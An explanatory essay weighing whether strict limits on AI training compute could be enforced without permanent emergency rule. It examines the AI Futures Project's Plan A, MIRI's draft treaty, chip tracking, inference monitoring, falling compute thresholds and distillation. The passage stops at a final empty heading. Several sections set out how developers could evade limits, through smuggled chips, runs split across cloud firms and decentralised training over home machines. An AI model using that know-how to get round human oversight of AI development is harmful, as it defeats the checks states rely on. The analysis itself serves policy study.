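# Can strict limits on AI development be enforced without permanent emergency government?

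## The objection and its steps

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far, such as the newest systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. To make one, a company runs a training program that adjusts billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone can download these open-weight models.

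Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Proposals for legal limits usually rely on it because a regulator can estimate it before the model exists, while nobody can say in advance how capable the model will be. In 2023 a group of forecasters and activists held an online debate on pausing AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that most of them had in mind a ban on, for example, models with more training compute than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that spring.

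The arithmetic runs on AI chips, which are specialised data-centre processors. People count them in H100 equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) puts its price at $40,000. A frontier training run takes tens of thousands of these chips or more, so it happens in large data centres that use a lot of power.

Some people want governments to stop AI development, or at least hold it below a ceiling. A development limit is a law that does either. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, argues that no state gains from an uncontrollable technology that would end every state's sovereignty and could wipe out humanity. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives the reasoning in more detail in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He argues that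 making each generation of models safe takes time, and that developers who never have enough time will eventually build something they cannot control.

Carlsmith uses a race between two countries, with made-up numbers, to show why rivals might both prefer to slow down. If your country builds superintelligence first, humanity faces a 50% chance of extinction. If the other country does, the chance is 60%, and if neither rushes, it is 10%. Your country should rush if the other does, but if the other holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, which is probably more than victory is worth.

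How long a limit would have to last is much less settled. Semafor reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project wants a temporary pause by the US and China. Carlsmith thinks a coalition of countries could control chips well enough to halt AI development for at least a few years, but doubts that anyone could do so for decades. The length matters because a power that a government needs for three years is easier to take back than one it needs for thirty.

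Critics answer that enforcement would take a police state, and that the police state would outlive the danger. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a roundup of responses to the AI Futures Project's plan, a list of the ten main criticisms includes the charge that controls on compute equal authoritarian dystopia. Few critics spell out the steps. Several writers argue parts of the case, though, and their parts add up to five claims:

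1. A development limit works only if the state can detect people who break it.
2. Detecting them means surveillance of a great many people, most of whom have done nothing wrong.
3. Surveillance on that scale, and the force to act on it, need exceptional executive power.
4. Such power concentrates in few hands.
5. Whoever holds it does not give it back.

The conclusion follows by this route only if all five claims hold. If someone thinks each claim is 80% likely given the ones above it, the probability that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. That falls far short of showing that "a limit means tyranny", but it is an alarmingly high risk of something nobody could undo. A critic can therefore concede some doubt at every step and still have a strong case, and a defender of limits has to show that at least one of the claims is weak.

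### From detection to surveillance

Hardly anyone disputes that enforcing a limit requires detecting violations, since a frontier model can be worth a fortune and a company that trains one in secret will not report itself. The dispute is over whether detection can work between countries. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) repeats an argument that the same critics made earlier in the journal *Telecommunications Policy*. They argue that a moratorium would need every government and every firm in the computer industry to comply, and that powers such as the US, China and Russia don't trust one another enough to stop and don't want rivals inspecting their advanced hardware and software.

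This is an argument from futility, and it conflicts with the fear of tyranny, because a limit that nobody can enforce does not produce a police state. Cases where states or firms quietly broke promises that no one was checking would confirm that limits need detection. A limit that held without inspectors, perhaps because a few suppliers refused to sell, would refute that claim.

The objection gets its force from the step from detection to mass surveillance, and the usual source for that step is Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He argues that banning physics research would fail because someone would rediscover the secret, and that confiscating glass would fail too. A small fraction of people would destroy cities whatever the penalty,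 so a state could survive only by catching all of them beforehand.

Bostrom hypothesises that technology will at some point reach a level like this, at which devastation becomes extremely likely unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have limited means of preventive policing and no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and their populations have very mixed motives. To show what enough policing might look like, he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI software screens the feed, and officers step in when it flags something. He calculates that the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global output, at about $140 per person per year.

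Critics of an AI pause often quote this vignette. Bostrom gives no overall verdict on whether anyone should build such a system, and he says narrower measures can partly protect against particular dangers. More importantly, he developed the panopticon for technologies that one person can use to destroy a city. He puts the race to build superintelligence in a footnote to a different problem, in which a few powerful actors have incentives to take dangerous risks. For that problem, he doubts that domestic surveillance would help much and looks to enforceable agreements between states.

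Whether Bostrom's argument applies to AI depends on what it takes to train a dangerous model. In his account, restricting materials works very well against some threats but is useless against those whose ingredients are already everywhere. Dangerous training would resemble the case of enriched uranium if it needs a warehouse of rare chips, and that of glass and batteries if it needs only a few laptops.

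*Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* makes a separate argument, which holds even if chips stay rare. Its author, who advised the US government on export controls for AI chips, thinks the comparison with uranium fails. Uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can track it without monitoring everyone who uses the electric grid. AI chips have countless legitimate uses. The author spent months looking for a technical way to single out only the dangerous uses while preserving everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably was none.

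One expert's failed search is evidence, though not proof. It applies mainly to rules about what chips compute, and much less to rules about where chips are and who owns them. The author accepts some rules of the second kind, including export controls and some know-your-customer requirements for sellers.

Policing research is a third way that limits on AI could lead to mass surveillance. Researchers keep finding ways to train the same model with less compute, and they can do this work without a conspicuous building. Carlsmith, who supports restraint, writes that a surveillance apparatus able to rule out such secret research would be "extremely scary in itself", and much scarier than the one needed for chip controls.

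The surveillance claim depends on how many people inspectors would have to monitor. It is stronger if someone could hide a forbidden training run on ordinary computers, if inspectors would have to read the work of innocent customers, or if a limit would have to cover research as well as training. It fails if the list of sites stays short for as long as the limit has to last and inspectors can tell a permitted job from a forbidden one without looking at its content.

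### Emergency powers and standing powers

The executive (a president or prime minister and the departments below) may use an emergency power only after declaring an emergency, or only while one lasts. A curfew is an example, since police cannot normally order a whole city indoors. A standing power is part of ordinary law, and officials can use it at any time without declaring an emergency. A health inspector who walks into a restaurant kitchen is using one. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says he expects rules on AI chips to work like those on addictive medicines. American factories that make Xanax register with the government and submit to inspection, the pharmacies that buy it do much the same, and most other people never notice.

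Bostrom argues that a state would have to build a system of control beforehand and keep it on standby, because a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to react. He admits that this amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism", which carries a risk even if nobody intends to use the system. The objection assumes, among other things, that AI would at some point put a government under that kind of time pressure.

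Emergency powers and standing powers carry different risks. An emergency power lets the executive act broadly and at once, and the legislature and the courts review its actions later, if at all. But somebody usually has to keep asserting that the emergency continues, and others can dispute it. With a standing power, the legislature has normally set the terms in advance and the courts know the procedure, but nobody has to renew it, and it can expand for decades with little notice.

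A government with enough power under ordinary law could watch as many people as one that rules by decree. Showing that ordinary law could enforce a limit on AI would therefore answer only part of the objection, because how far that law reaches also matters.

The claim about exceptional power is more plausible if governments that try to restrain AI repeatedly use emergency orders, or stretch old statutes well past their purpose, because ordinary procedure is too slow or too weak. It fails if ordinary statutes, with warrants and appeals, already support inspections as intrusive as a limit on AI would require.

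### Who ends up holding the power

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who took part in the 2023 debate, applied the worry about concentration of power to the whole world. Belrose argues that if only some countries pause, research will move to the others. According to the summary on Astral Codex Ten, illegal labs would rent hardware abroad, the least cautious researchers would join labs in countries that have not paused (which they could do remotely), and governments that have paused would be tempted to go to war with those that have not. If every country pauses, Belrose argues, some authority must be strong enough to enforce the pause on all of them, and that authority raises the risk of lasting tyranny.

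David Manheim, another participant, replied that most arms treaties do some good without working perfectly and that none has yet led to global tyranny. Alexander went further and called the worry about world dictatorship "silly", arguing that global treaties usually fail because states do not sign them or because they do not work.

Neither reply fully answers Belrose, who is discussing the rare treaty that succeeds despite very strong incentives to cheat. But Belrose's second prong concerns a pause that binds the whole world, so it gives little reason to fear a limit that one country imposes on its own companies.

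The *Draconian measures* essay argues that strict control over the world's chips would be dangerous even without a world government. Whoever ran the controls would gain power both from their severity and from the importance of chips. The essay adds that democracies are backsliding, so the people who inherit the controls are more likely than usual to abuse them, and might use them to make their own rule permanent. It concludes that the resulting future could be worse than no future at all, and that the risk of it is probably greater than the risk the controls would remove.

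That last judgement is the author's own estimate, with no model or numbers to support it. The point about timing is harder to dismiss, because it does not assume that anyone sets up the controls in bad faith.

Carlsmith shares the fear of concentrated power and tries to identify when it applies. A regulator can permit or halt development without owning the technology. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies aircraft but does not build them. Carlsmith thinks power becomes dangerously concentrated when a limit merges all developers into a single project, or when one state uses military dominance to enforce the limit on others. Both are more likely across borders, where no neutral regulator exists.

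He also points out that unrestrained AI development may itself put enormous power in the hands of a few companies or governments. A critic therefore has to show that a limit would concentrate power more than unrestrained development would.

The concentration claim would be stronger if officials can shut down a company at their own discretion, or if judges accept the government's word on the danger (known as deference). It would be weaker if courts overturn such orders in time to matter, or if regulators have had the power to close an industry's companies for decades without taking the industry over.

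### A permanent rule and a permanent emergency

In the 2023 debate over pausing AI, Matthew Barnett argued that temporary bans tend to become permanent. His examples, as Astral Codex Ten relays them, include the ban on above-ground nuclear tests, which began as a moratorium, and American nuclear regulation, which grew so strict that hardly anyone built a plant for decades. He thought an AI pause might likewise drag on until it either collapsed or needed ever harsher international pressure to maintain. He doubted that anyone could make a pause last indefinitely without a global police state.

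These examples show that rules can become permanent, but a permanent rule is different from permanent emergency government. Under permanent emergency government, exceptional executive powers stay in force with no effective vote, court or expiry date to end them. The ban on atmospheric nuclear tests has lasted for more than sixty years without putting anyone under emergency rule. Ordinary law can bind a few laboratories permanently, and emergency powers can last for years even if the rule they enforce changes every month.

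Barnett needs a further step to get from the first to the second. He argues that evasion gets easier as training gets cheaper, so the enforcers need more power every year. The fifth claim therefore depends on the second. If the number of people being watched does not grow, a lasting ban gives the state no new reason to grow either.

The other argument for permanence is that tools of control could be abused later even if the law restricts them now. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez on an imaginary network of cameras in homes that officials may switch on only with a warrant. Even if officials obeyed the law for years, the network would still be there, hard to dismantle, for the first government that wanted to abuse it. The economic historian Robert Higgs makes a broader argument, the ratchet thesis, that governments grow in each crisis and never shrink all the way back.

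Carlsmith suggests safeguards, including several independent oversight bodies and sunset clauses, which end a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A limit would also need an exit condition, a stated fact or event that requires it to end. He warns that some advocates set this bar far too high by asking for something like a formal proof that further AI development is safe. If nobody can meet the condition, a temporary limit becomes permanent without a vote to make it so.

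This claim can be tested against a longer historical record than the other four. Emergency laws that legislatures renew year after year with little debate would support it, as would wartime agencies that outlived their wars. Powers that ended on schedule would count against it, but only if the reason they ended is clear. A control that lapsed because the war was over is weak evidence about AI, since nobody may ever announce that the danger from AI has passed. The most informative cases are those where a vote, a court or an expiry date ended a power that the executive still wanted to keep.

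## What inspectors would have to watch

The number of people inspectors would have to watch depends on the limit's rules, and two proposals describe their rules in enough detail to check. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the US and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development together and delay superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project calls this deal Plan A and announced it as "the least bad plan we currently know of".

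The stricter proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants frontier AI development halted. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that could stop this work for decades.

Both proposals start with chips, as do nearly all others. An advisory brief from the United Nations (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising places to check on frontier developers, because governments can control where hardware goes or change how it works. MIRI's *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) compares a range of plans for restraining AI, all of which need chip tracking, monitoring of data centres or limits on manufacturing.

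### How long a training run takes

A simple formula explains the interest in chips:

time = C / (N × p × u)

C is the training compute, N is the number of chips, and p is the speed of each chip, about 10¹⁵ operations a second for an H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so in practice they reach only a share of that speed, u, for which 0.4 is a reasonable guess.

MIRI's draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs need neither. The draft also forbids keeping more than 16 H100 equivalents outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

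| Training compute | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 96,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 18 days | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 years | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 495 years | 8 years | 30 days |

A developer who wants to finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in a month needs about 96,000 chips, which cost nearly $4 billion at $40,000 each. A cluster that size would be hard to hide. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the largest systems have more than 100,000 chips and use as much electricity as a medium-sized city.

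The middle of the range is harder to police. Someone willing to wait a year could reach 10²⁴ FLOP with about 80 chips, which would cost some $3 million and fit in one room. How much inspectors have to search therefore depends heavily on the legal limit. They can enforce a limit of 10²⁶ by looking for buildings with the power supply of a city, but to enforce MIRI's limit they have to find single rooms of chips.

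MIRI set a low threshold for training compute because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. Some models that anyone can download already exceed it. MIRI estimates that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

The 16-chip rule makes the banned runs very slow, but it would not expose someone who skipped the approval that a mid-sized run needs. A permitted, unmonitored cluster can pass 10²² FLOP in 18 days and 10²³ in six months.

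The formula assumes that all the chips work closely together, but chips in scattered buildings lose a lot of time exchanging data. Astral Codex Ten puts the largest decentralised training run so far at about 0.1% of frontier scale.

### Factories and buyers

Under Plan A, every factory that makes AI chips would register with its government and submit to inspection. There are few such factories. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander names Nvidia and Huawei among the chip designers, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the US and SMIC in China among the manufacturers. The two governments would tell these companies to ship only to licensed customers, and auditors from both would check that they did. The auditors would need to know how many chips leave the factory and where they go, but not what anyone does with them.

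Buyers must also register, submit to inspection and get permission to resell. Under Plan A, the typical buyer is a company like Google. MIRI's rule would cover many more organisations, because its threshold of 16 H100s is equivalent to two standard servers. A university department or start-up with three servers would have to move them into a monitored facility. The rule would still apply only to organisations that own expensive equipment, and not to private individuals.

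Some controls on AI chips already exist. Between 2022 and 2025 the US Commerce Department presumed that it would refuse licences to export advanced AI chips to China. In December 2025 it decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, according to a Semafor report cited in IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). On 15 January 2026 the department issued a rule that it would decide case by case on chips that score below 21,000 on its measure of processing performance and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. The department still presumes that it will refuse licences for faster chips, such as Nvidia's B200.

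The new policy came with conditions, and Astral Codex Ten lists five:

- Chipmakers have to verify who their customers are, as banks do.
- They have to prove that those customers verify *their* customers in the same way.
- They have to certify that customers have promised not to disclose the weights of any model trained on the chips without informing the US government.
- They have to certify the physical security of their customers' customers, so that nobody can steal the chips.
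- They have to send the chips to an independent lab, which confirms that they are no faster than reported.

The condition on model weights goes furthest because it covers what a buyer makes with the chips, not only who holds them. But these conditions apply to sales to China, so an American company that buys the same chips for a data centre in Ohio does not face them. The Commerce Department also worked on a broader export rule, with licensing tiers based on how much computing capacity a buyer planned. It sent a draft to other departments in late February 2026, and Tom's Hardware reported in March that the draft had disappeared from the regulatory tracker without explanation.

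Paperwork alone has not been enough to keep track of the chips. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two leading AI supercomputers. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used Chinese government records and trade data to trace the routes, which include university purchases and Southeast Asian middlemen. Kondi also mapped the ownership of a company that imported $4.6 billion worth of chips and was already under US scrutiny.

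One of Plan A's main numbers is its estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of the world's existing AI chips. They would find most of these in enormous data centres and the rest through the sales records of companies like Nvidia and TSMC. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing capacity, wrote in April 2026 that one million H100 equivalents came to about 5% of the world's total, which makes the total roughly 20 million. The missing 1.5% would then be about 300,000 H100 equivalents. If each smuggled chip counts as one H100, the smugglers alone have moved more than that.

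The comparison is a little unfair to Plan A. Smuggled chips are hidden from American officials, but many of them probably run in Chinese data centres that Beijing could list. The plan depends on Beijing listing those data centres, or on American auditors noticing when it doesn't.

Three hundred thousand chips in one place could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in ten days, but they would need as much electricity as a city. Split into unregistered lots of 16, with one lot per room, they would fill almost 19,000 rooms. Plan A calculates that a covert project using the missing chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. Plan A also reports that intuitions about this model differed during the writing and that it remains quite uncertain.

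MIRI's treaty allows less slack, so it requires a more aggressive search. Intelligence agencies and police would look for chips through mandatory reporting, supply-chain records, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Of the hardware rules in either proposal, this search comes closest to what critics have in mind, because the searchers do not know in advance who has the chips. Power companies would have to hand over customers' records, and inspectors would visit some people who had no chips.

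### Data centres

Under Plan A, data centres register, submit to inspection and meet a high standard of security against cyberattacks. The two countries move nearly all their chips into licensed sites, called "whitesites", and each sends auditors to the other's. Eventually the chips would carry cryptographic software that lets either government stop them at any time. Until that is ready, the plan uses cruder kill switches. A kill switch gives two governments the power to cut off every business that relies on the data centre, but it doesn't show them what any customer is doing.

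Public counts of these sites are incomplete. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* lists more than 500 systems, each of which had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system when it started up. The paper estimates that these make up only 10–20% of existing capacity. If they make up the same share of the number of systems, there are between 2,500 and 5,000. Inspectors could visit that many. A 16-chip rule would add many more small sites, which nobody has counted.

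*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to check where chips are. Inspectors can count them on site, which could start at once but needs physical access. Alternatively, the chips can transmit proof of their approximate location. Neither method reveals what the chips are computing.

To enforce a limit on training, though, inspectors would have to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. A registered data centre with 96,000 chips can break MIRI's ban in seven hours, and the building looks the same from outside whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

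### Training runs

Plan A would require developers to publish basic facts about their training, such as the size of each run, in a public database, and to be able to prove that they are running the code they say they are. It would also set a ceiling on AI capabilities that both countries raise together. MIRI, by contrast, would give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, at least at first. Their first task would be to tell training apart from inference, the everyday running of a finished model. For runs between the two thresholds, they would also check that developers used only approved methods.

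Ideally, inspectors could do this without reading anything. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) tests one approach, in which an owner declares what a chip is doing and a monitor compares the electric current the chip draws with a reference for that kind of job. The method is new, and its open questions include whether the signal stays stable over time and how often the monitor would raise an alarm.

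In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026), who also co-wrote Plan A, propose that each AI company log every job on its chips in a database. Auditors would check the database, and the public would see a summary. In their example, slowing down means cutting the share of computing that goes to research on more capable models from 66% to 20%, with 51% then serving customers. The sample log records the account behind each customer job and the number of tokens (fragments of text) it used, but not the text itself.

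Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version would not hold up against companies determined to cheat. They think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to show whether a company had slowed down, but much too imprecise to enforce a ban, because 6% of a million chips is 60,000, which could finish a 10²⁶ run in seven weeks.

The hardware for stricter checks does not exist in usable form. In *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, Perrigo (2026) found a small group of engineers working on it, and Alexander thinks it could be ready in one or two years. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates the readiness of many of the necessary tools as low. David (in Somerville) (2026), who does not claim to be an expert, concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey posted on 1 December, that a treaty to pause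 training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites; better tools would let the data centres turn back on.

A total shutdown would badly damage the economy but intrude fairly little on privacy, because inspectors would only have to confirm that the machines are off. A limit that lets customers keep using AI would do much less economic damage, but inspectors would have to check what the machines are doing. The *Draconian measures* essay objects that nobody can single out the dangerous uses of chips while protecting everyone else's privacy, and that objection applies to the second kind of limit.

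### Researchers

MIRI's proposed treaty would also restrict research that makes training cheaper. Governments would check on researchers through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering. MIRI says that these checks should be non-invasive and estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists "tracking personnel" and "surveillance of AI research activities" among the measures that some plans need.

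Tens of thousands of researchers is a tiny share of any population, but they would be watched for what they know and might think of, and intelligence gathering about scientists tends to take in their colleagues and correspondents. Scher and colleagues admit that tracking researchers, centralising AI infrastructure and monitoring training could serve an authoritarian government, but argue that narrow legal authority, transparency and oversight by several countries would reduce that danger. They also argue that the present course is worse, since it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

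Plan A handles the same problem by making AI research public. Anyone could then see a dangerous advance and object to it. Companies would lose their trade secrets, but the state would have much less reason to question scientists.

### The "global panopticon"

After Plan A came out, several people called its chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text but speaks only for himself, answered with his comparison to controlled drugs. He guessed that the rules would make the chip industry more heavily regulated than about 95% of American industries, up from around the middle, and raise chip prices by a few percent. No inspector would check anyone's laptop. Even the ban on new open-weight models, which the plan starts after 2030, would work by stopping large companies from training them rather than by searching for copies.

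He also pointed to the January export conditions, which resemble what Plan A's critics fear, and could not recall any of those critics objecting to them. This is a good argument against people who think that any customer check on chips leads to tyranny. It is a weaker argument for Plan A itself, because the export conditions apply to one foreign market and Plan A's rules would also cover every domestic buyer.

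Alexander has the stronger argument on factories, buyers and buildings. Even on a generous count, inspectors would watch the staff and customers of some thousands of organisations, and would mostly learn how many chips they have.

His essay does not discuss the plan's monitoring of AI traffic. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique, points out that Plan A would have governments monitor inference through optical taps, which copy the signals passing through a data centre's fibre cables, and that the taps would let them read the content as plain text. If businesses, engineers and political campaigns all come to work through AI, as Plan A's authors expect, a government with access to inference can see nearly everything they do. Once companies stop releasing open-weight models, nobody can avoid the taps by running the newest model on a private machine.

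Plan A includes a privacy rule, zero data retention, under which AI companies keep no record of what customers ask. According to the critique, this rule offers little protection. The plan caps it at 100,000 H100 equivalents worldwide. A weaker, probabilistic form covers up to 100 million, and up to 100 billion run with no such protection. The caps would hardly matter today, because the world has only about 20 million H100 equivalents and the weaker form could cover them all. If computing grew to fill the caps, full privacy would apply to one chip in a million.

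Alexander's other defence is that AI companies already read people's conversations. Months before a gunman killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI banned the gunman's account over violent posts. About a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police, but they did not. The example shows that chatbot users have less privacy than they may think. But people can stop using OpenAI's products, and the company could choose whether to go to the police. Government-run taps would remove both limits.

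In the comments on the critique, someone from the plan's side replied that Plan A would "still work OK" with much more private inference and without the ban on open-weight models. If so, the plan could do without its most intrusive part. Another commenter doubted that the governments would see it that way, because each would prefer the same deal without the privacy rule and neither has a reason to insist on it. Alexander has a similar worry, that a less idealistic government could pass the open-weight ban and skip the rules meant to distribute power.

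## How the watched area widens as training gets cheaper

Inspectors can limit themselves to a few thousand sites only while training a dangerous model takes thousands of chips. The number of chips needed keeps falling, so a critic could accept that inspectors would at first visit only factories and data centres, but predict that they will eventually inspect universities, small firms and homes.

Suppose a limit forbids training runs above T₀ operations because the first dangerous models need about that much. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every h months, then after t months they have halved it t/h times. To forbid the same models, the threshold has to fall to:

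T(t) = T₀ × 2^(−t/h)

If h is 8 months, five years contain 7.5 halvings, so the threshold has to fall about 180-fold. If h is 36 months, it has to fall a little more than threefold.

The formula assumes that the permitted capability stays the same, as it would under MIRI's halt. Plan A's ceiling rises by agreement, and if it rose as fast as training methods improved, the threshold would not have to move.

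### How fast the threshold falls

The eight-month figure comes from a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) restates it as 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3.

Most newer estimates are faster. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale and found that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls about sixfold a year, with a range from no fall to 50-fold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses tenfold a year, a halving time of 3.6 months, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks only at the models that reached each capability level with the least compute between 2023 and 2025, and estimates a fall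 of 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

The table applies some of these rates to a limit of 10²⁶ operations, which the largest training runs have probably passed, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The table assumes an H100 runs at 40% of its top speed.

| Halving time | Fall in five years | H100s for a one-month run | H100s for a one-year run | Where they would fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
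| Today | none | 96,000 | 7,900 | Hyperscale data centres |
| 36 months | 3-fold | 30,000 | 2,500 | Large data centres |
| 18 months | 10-fold | 9,600 | 790 | Data centres |
| 8 months | 180-fold | 530 | 44 | Universities, small firms |
| 3.6 months | 100,000-fold | 1 | less than 1 | Homes |

The price of the hardware falls even faster than the chip count, because chips also improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. At the eight-month rate, the hardware price for a one-year run would fall from about $316 million today to roughly half a million dollars in five years.

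Scher and colleagues at MIRI write that the cluster size inspectors must monitor shrinks threefold each year if research continues. At that rate, their limit of 16 H100s would have to fall below a single H100 within three years, so monitoring could soon reach small owners.

There is a serious argument for the slow end of the table, because some improvements in training only help at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments in which a modern Transformer (the design behind today's language models) needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in runs of 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. The researchers, at MIT FutureTech, write in *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the innovations helping equally at every scale gave less than a tenfold gain in total over the last decade. A tenfold gain in ten years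 would mean that the compute needed halves every 36 months. If the rest of the progress came from scaling up, a cap on compute would slow it down without anyone policing research.

But those experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ operations, and the researchers extrapolated to 10²³. Ho finds the scale argument plausible but thinks better training data explains a large part of the gains, and notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. A lasting cap would also give researchers a new reason to work on small runs, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests they might then find ways to make ever better use of such runs.

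*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a related study by members of the MIT group, finds a gain of about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed, which corresponds to the 18-month row. A cap would probably slow progress from today's pace, but nobody has shown that it would lengthen the halving time to 36 months.

### Training across many homes

A forbidden run needs many chips, but they don't all have to be in one building. The main obstacle to spreading them out is slow connections. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* (2025), a typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, and machines that synchronised over it after every step would need 5,000 years to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. Developers reduce the data sent between machines by letting each one train alone for up to 500 steps before sharing its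 changes, and by sending only the largest changes, heavily rounded. Another method splits the model into stages, so each machine holds only one.

Astral Codex Ten's figure for the largest decentralised run, 0.1% of frontier scale, is about right. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters (weights) trained on 1.1 trillion tokens over the internet. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. Epoch AI had put earlier decentralised runs about a thousandfold below xAI's Grok 4, and this run is in the same range. But it reached almost half the level that MIRI's proposed treaty would ban outright.

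MIRI's hardware rule would still have covered the participants, because each needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Eight B200s equal roughly 18 H100s, just over the rule's limit of 16.

The training run described in *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) is a harder case for enforcement. It trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters in 40 days on 330 machines, most of them consumer graphics cards on ordinary internet connections, whose owners joined and left as they liked. The run reached 63% of the efficiency of a data centre with H100s. It used about 2.6 × 10²² operations, more than twice the level at which MIRI's treaty requires approval, and most of it ran on machines that neither the treaty nor Plan A would register.

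Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, or hundreds of millions of devices. Scaling up *Agora* gives a much lower number, because a good graphics card does far more work than a phone. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.3 million machines with such cards for 40 days.

The real number would be higher, since efficiency drops as more machines join. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 participants would need six times as much compute as a data centre to get the same result. Nobody could secretly recruit a million strangers either way, so Plan A's conclusion holds for now.

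That might no longer be true five years later. If the computing needed for the same capability halves every eight months, it would take about 7,000 machines like *Agora*'s, before counting those extra losses. If the computing needed falls tenfold a year, it would take 13.

Epoch AI thinks decentralised projects are unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade, although their training runs have grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. That is only partly reassuring, because an evader can break a limit by reaching the falling threshold without reaching the frontier. Folding@home, a volunteer network that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. A network that fast could finish a run at the lowered threshold in under three days.

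*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists possible responses. Governments could cap the memory of unmonitored clusters or lower the number of chips people may own unmonitored. Internet providers could look for traffic patterns typical of distributed training, or intelligence agencies could hunt for the operators. Scanning for traffic patterns would cover every customer of every provider, which is the mass surveillance that critics predict, even if the providers never read a message.

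*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that an evader could split a run across several cloud companies to stay under each one's reporting threshold, much as money launderers split deposits. It cites the scholar Milton Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so controlling it would mean controlling all such computing. Mueller's argument is too strong for 2026, when a frontier run still needs a huge data centre, but it becomes more plausible each time the cost of training halves.

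### Distillation

Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. This 33-fold reduction equals about five halvings, or more than three years of progress at a rate of one halving every eight months.

A limit that counts only the compute of the final training run would miss most of what went into a model trained on another model's outputs. The rule could count the other model's compute too, but an inspector who finds a small cluster cannot easily tell where the training data came from.

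Distillation lets an evader cheaply copy what the best existing model can do, but it helps much less in going beyond that model. It probably explains part of the fast rates in MIRI's catch-up estimate, so those rates would slow if no stronger models appeared to learn from. How much distillation weakens a limit therefore depends on whether governments act before someone trains a model that they consider too dangerous to copy.

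### Slowing research

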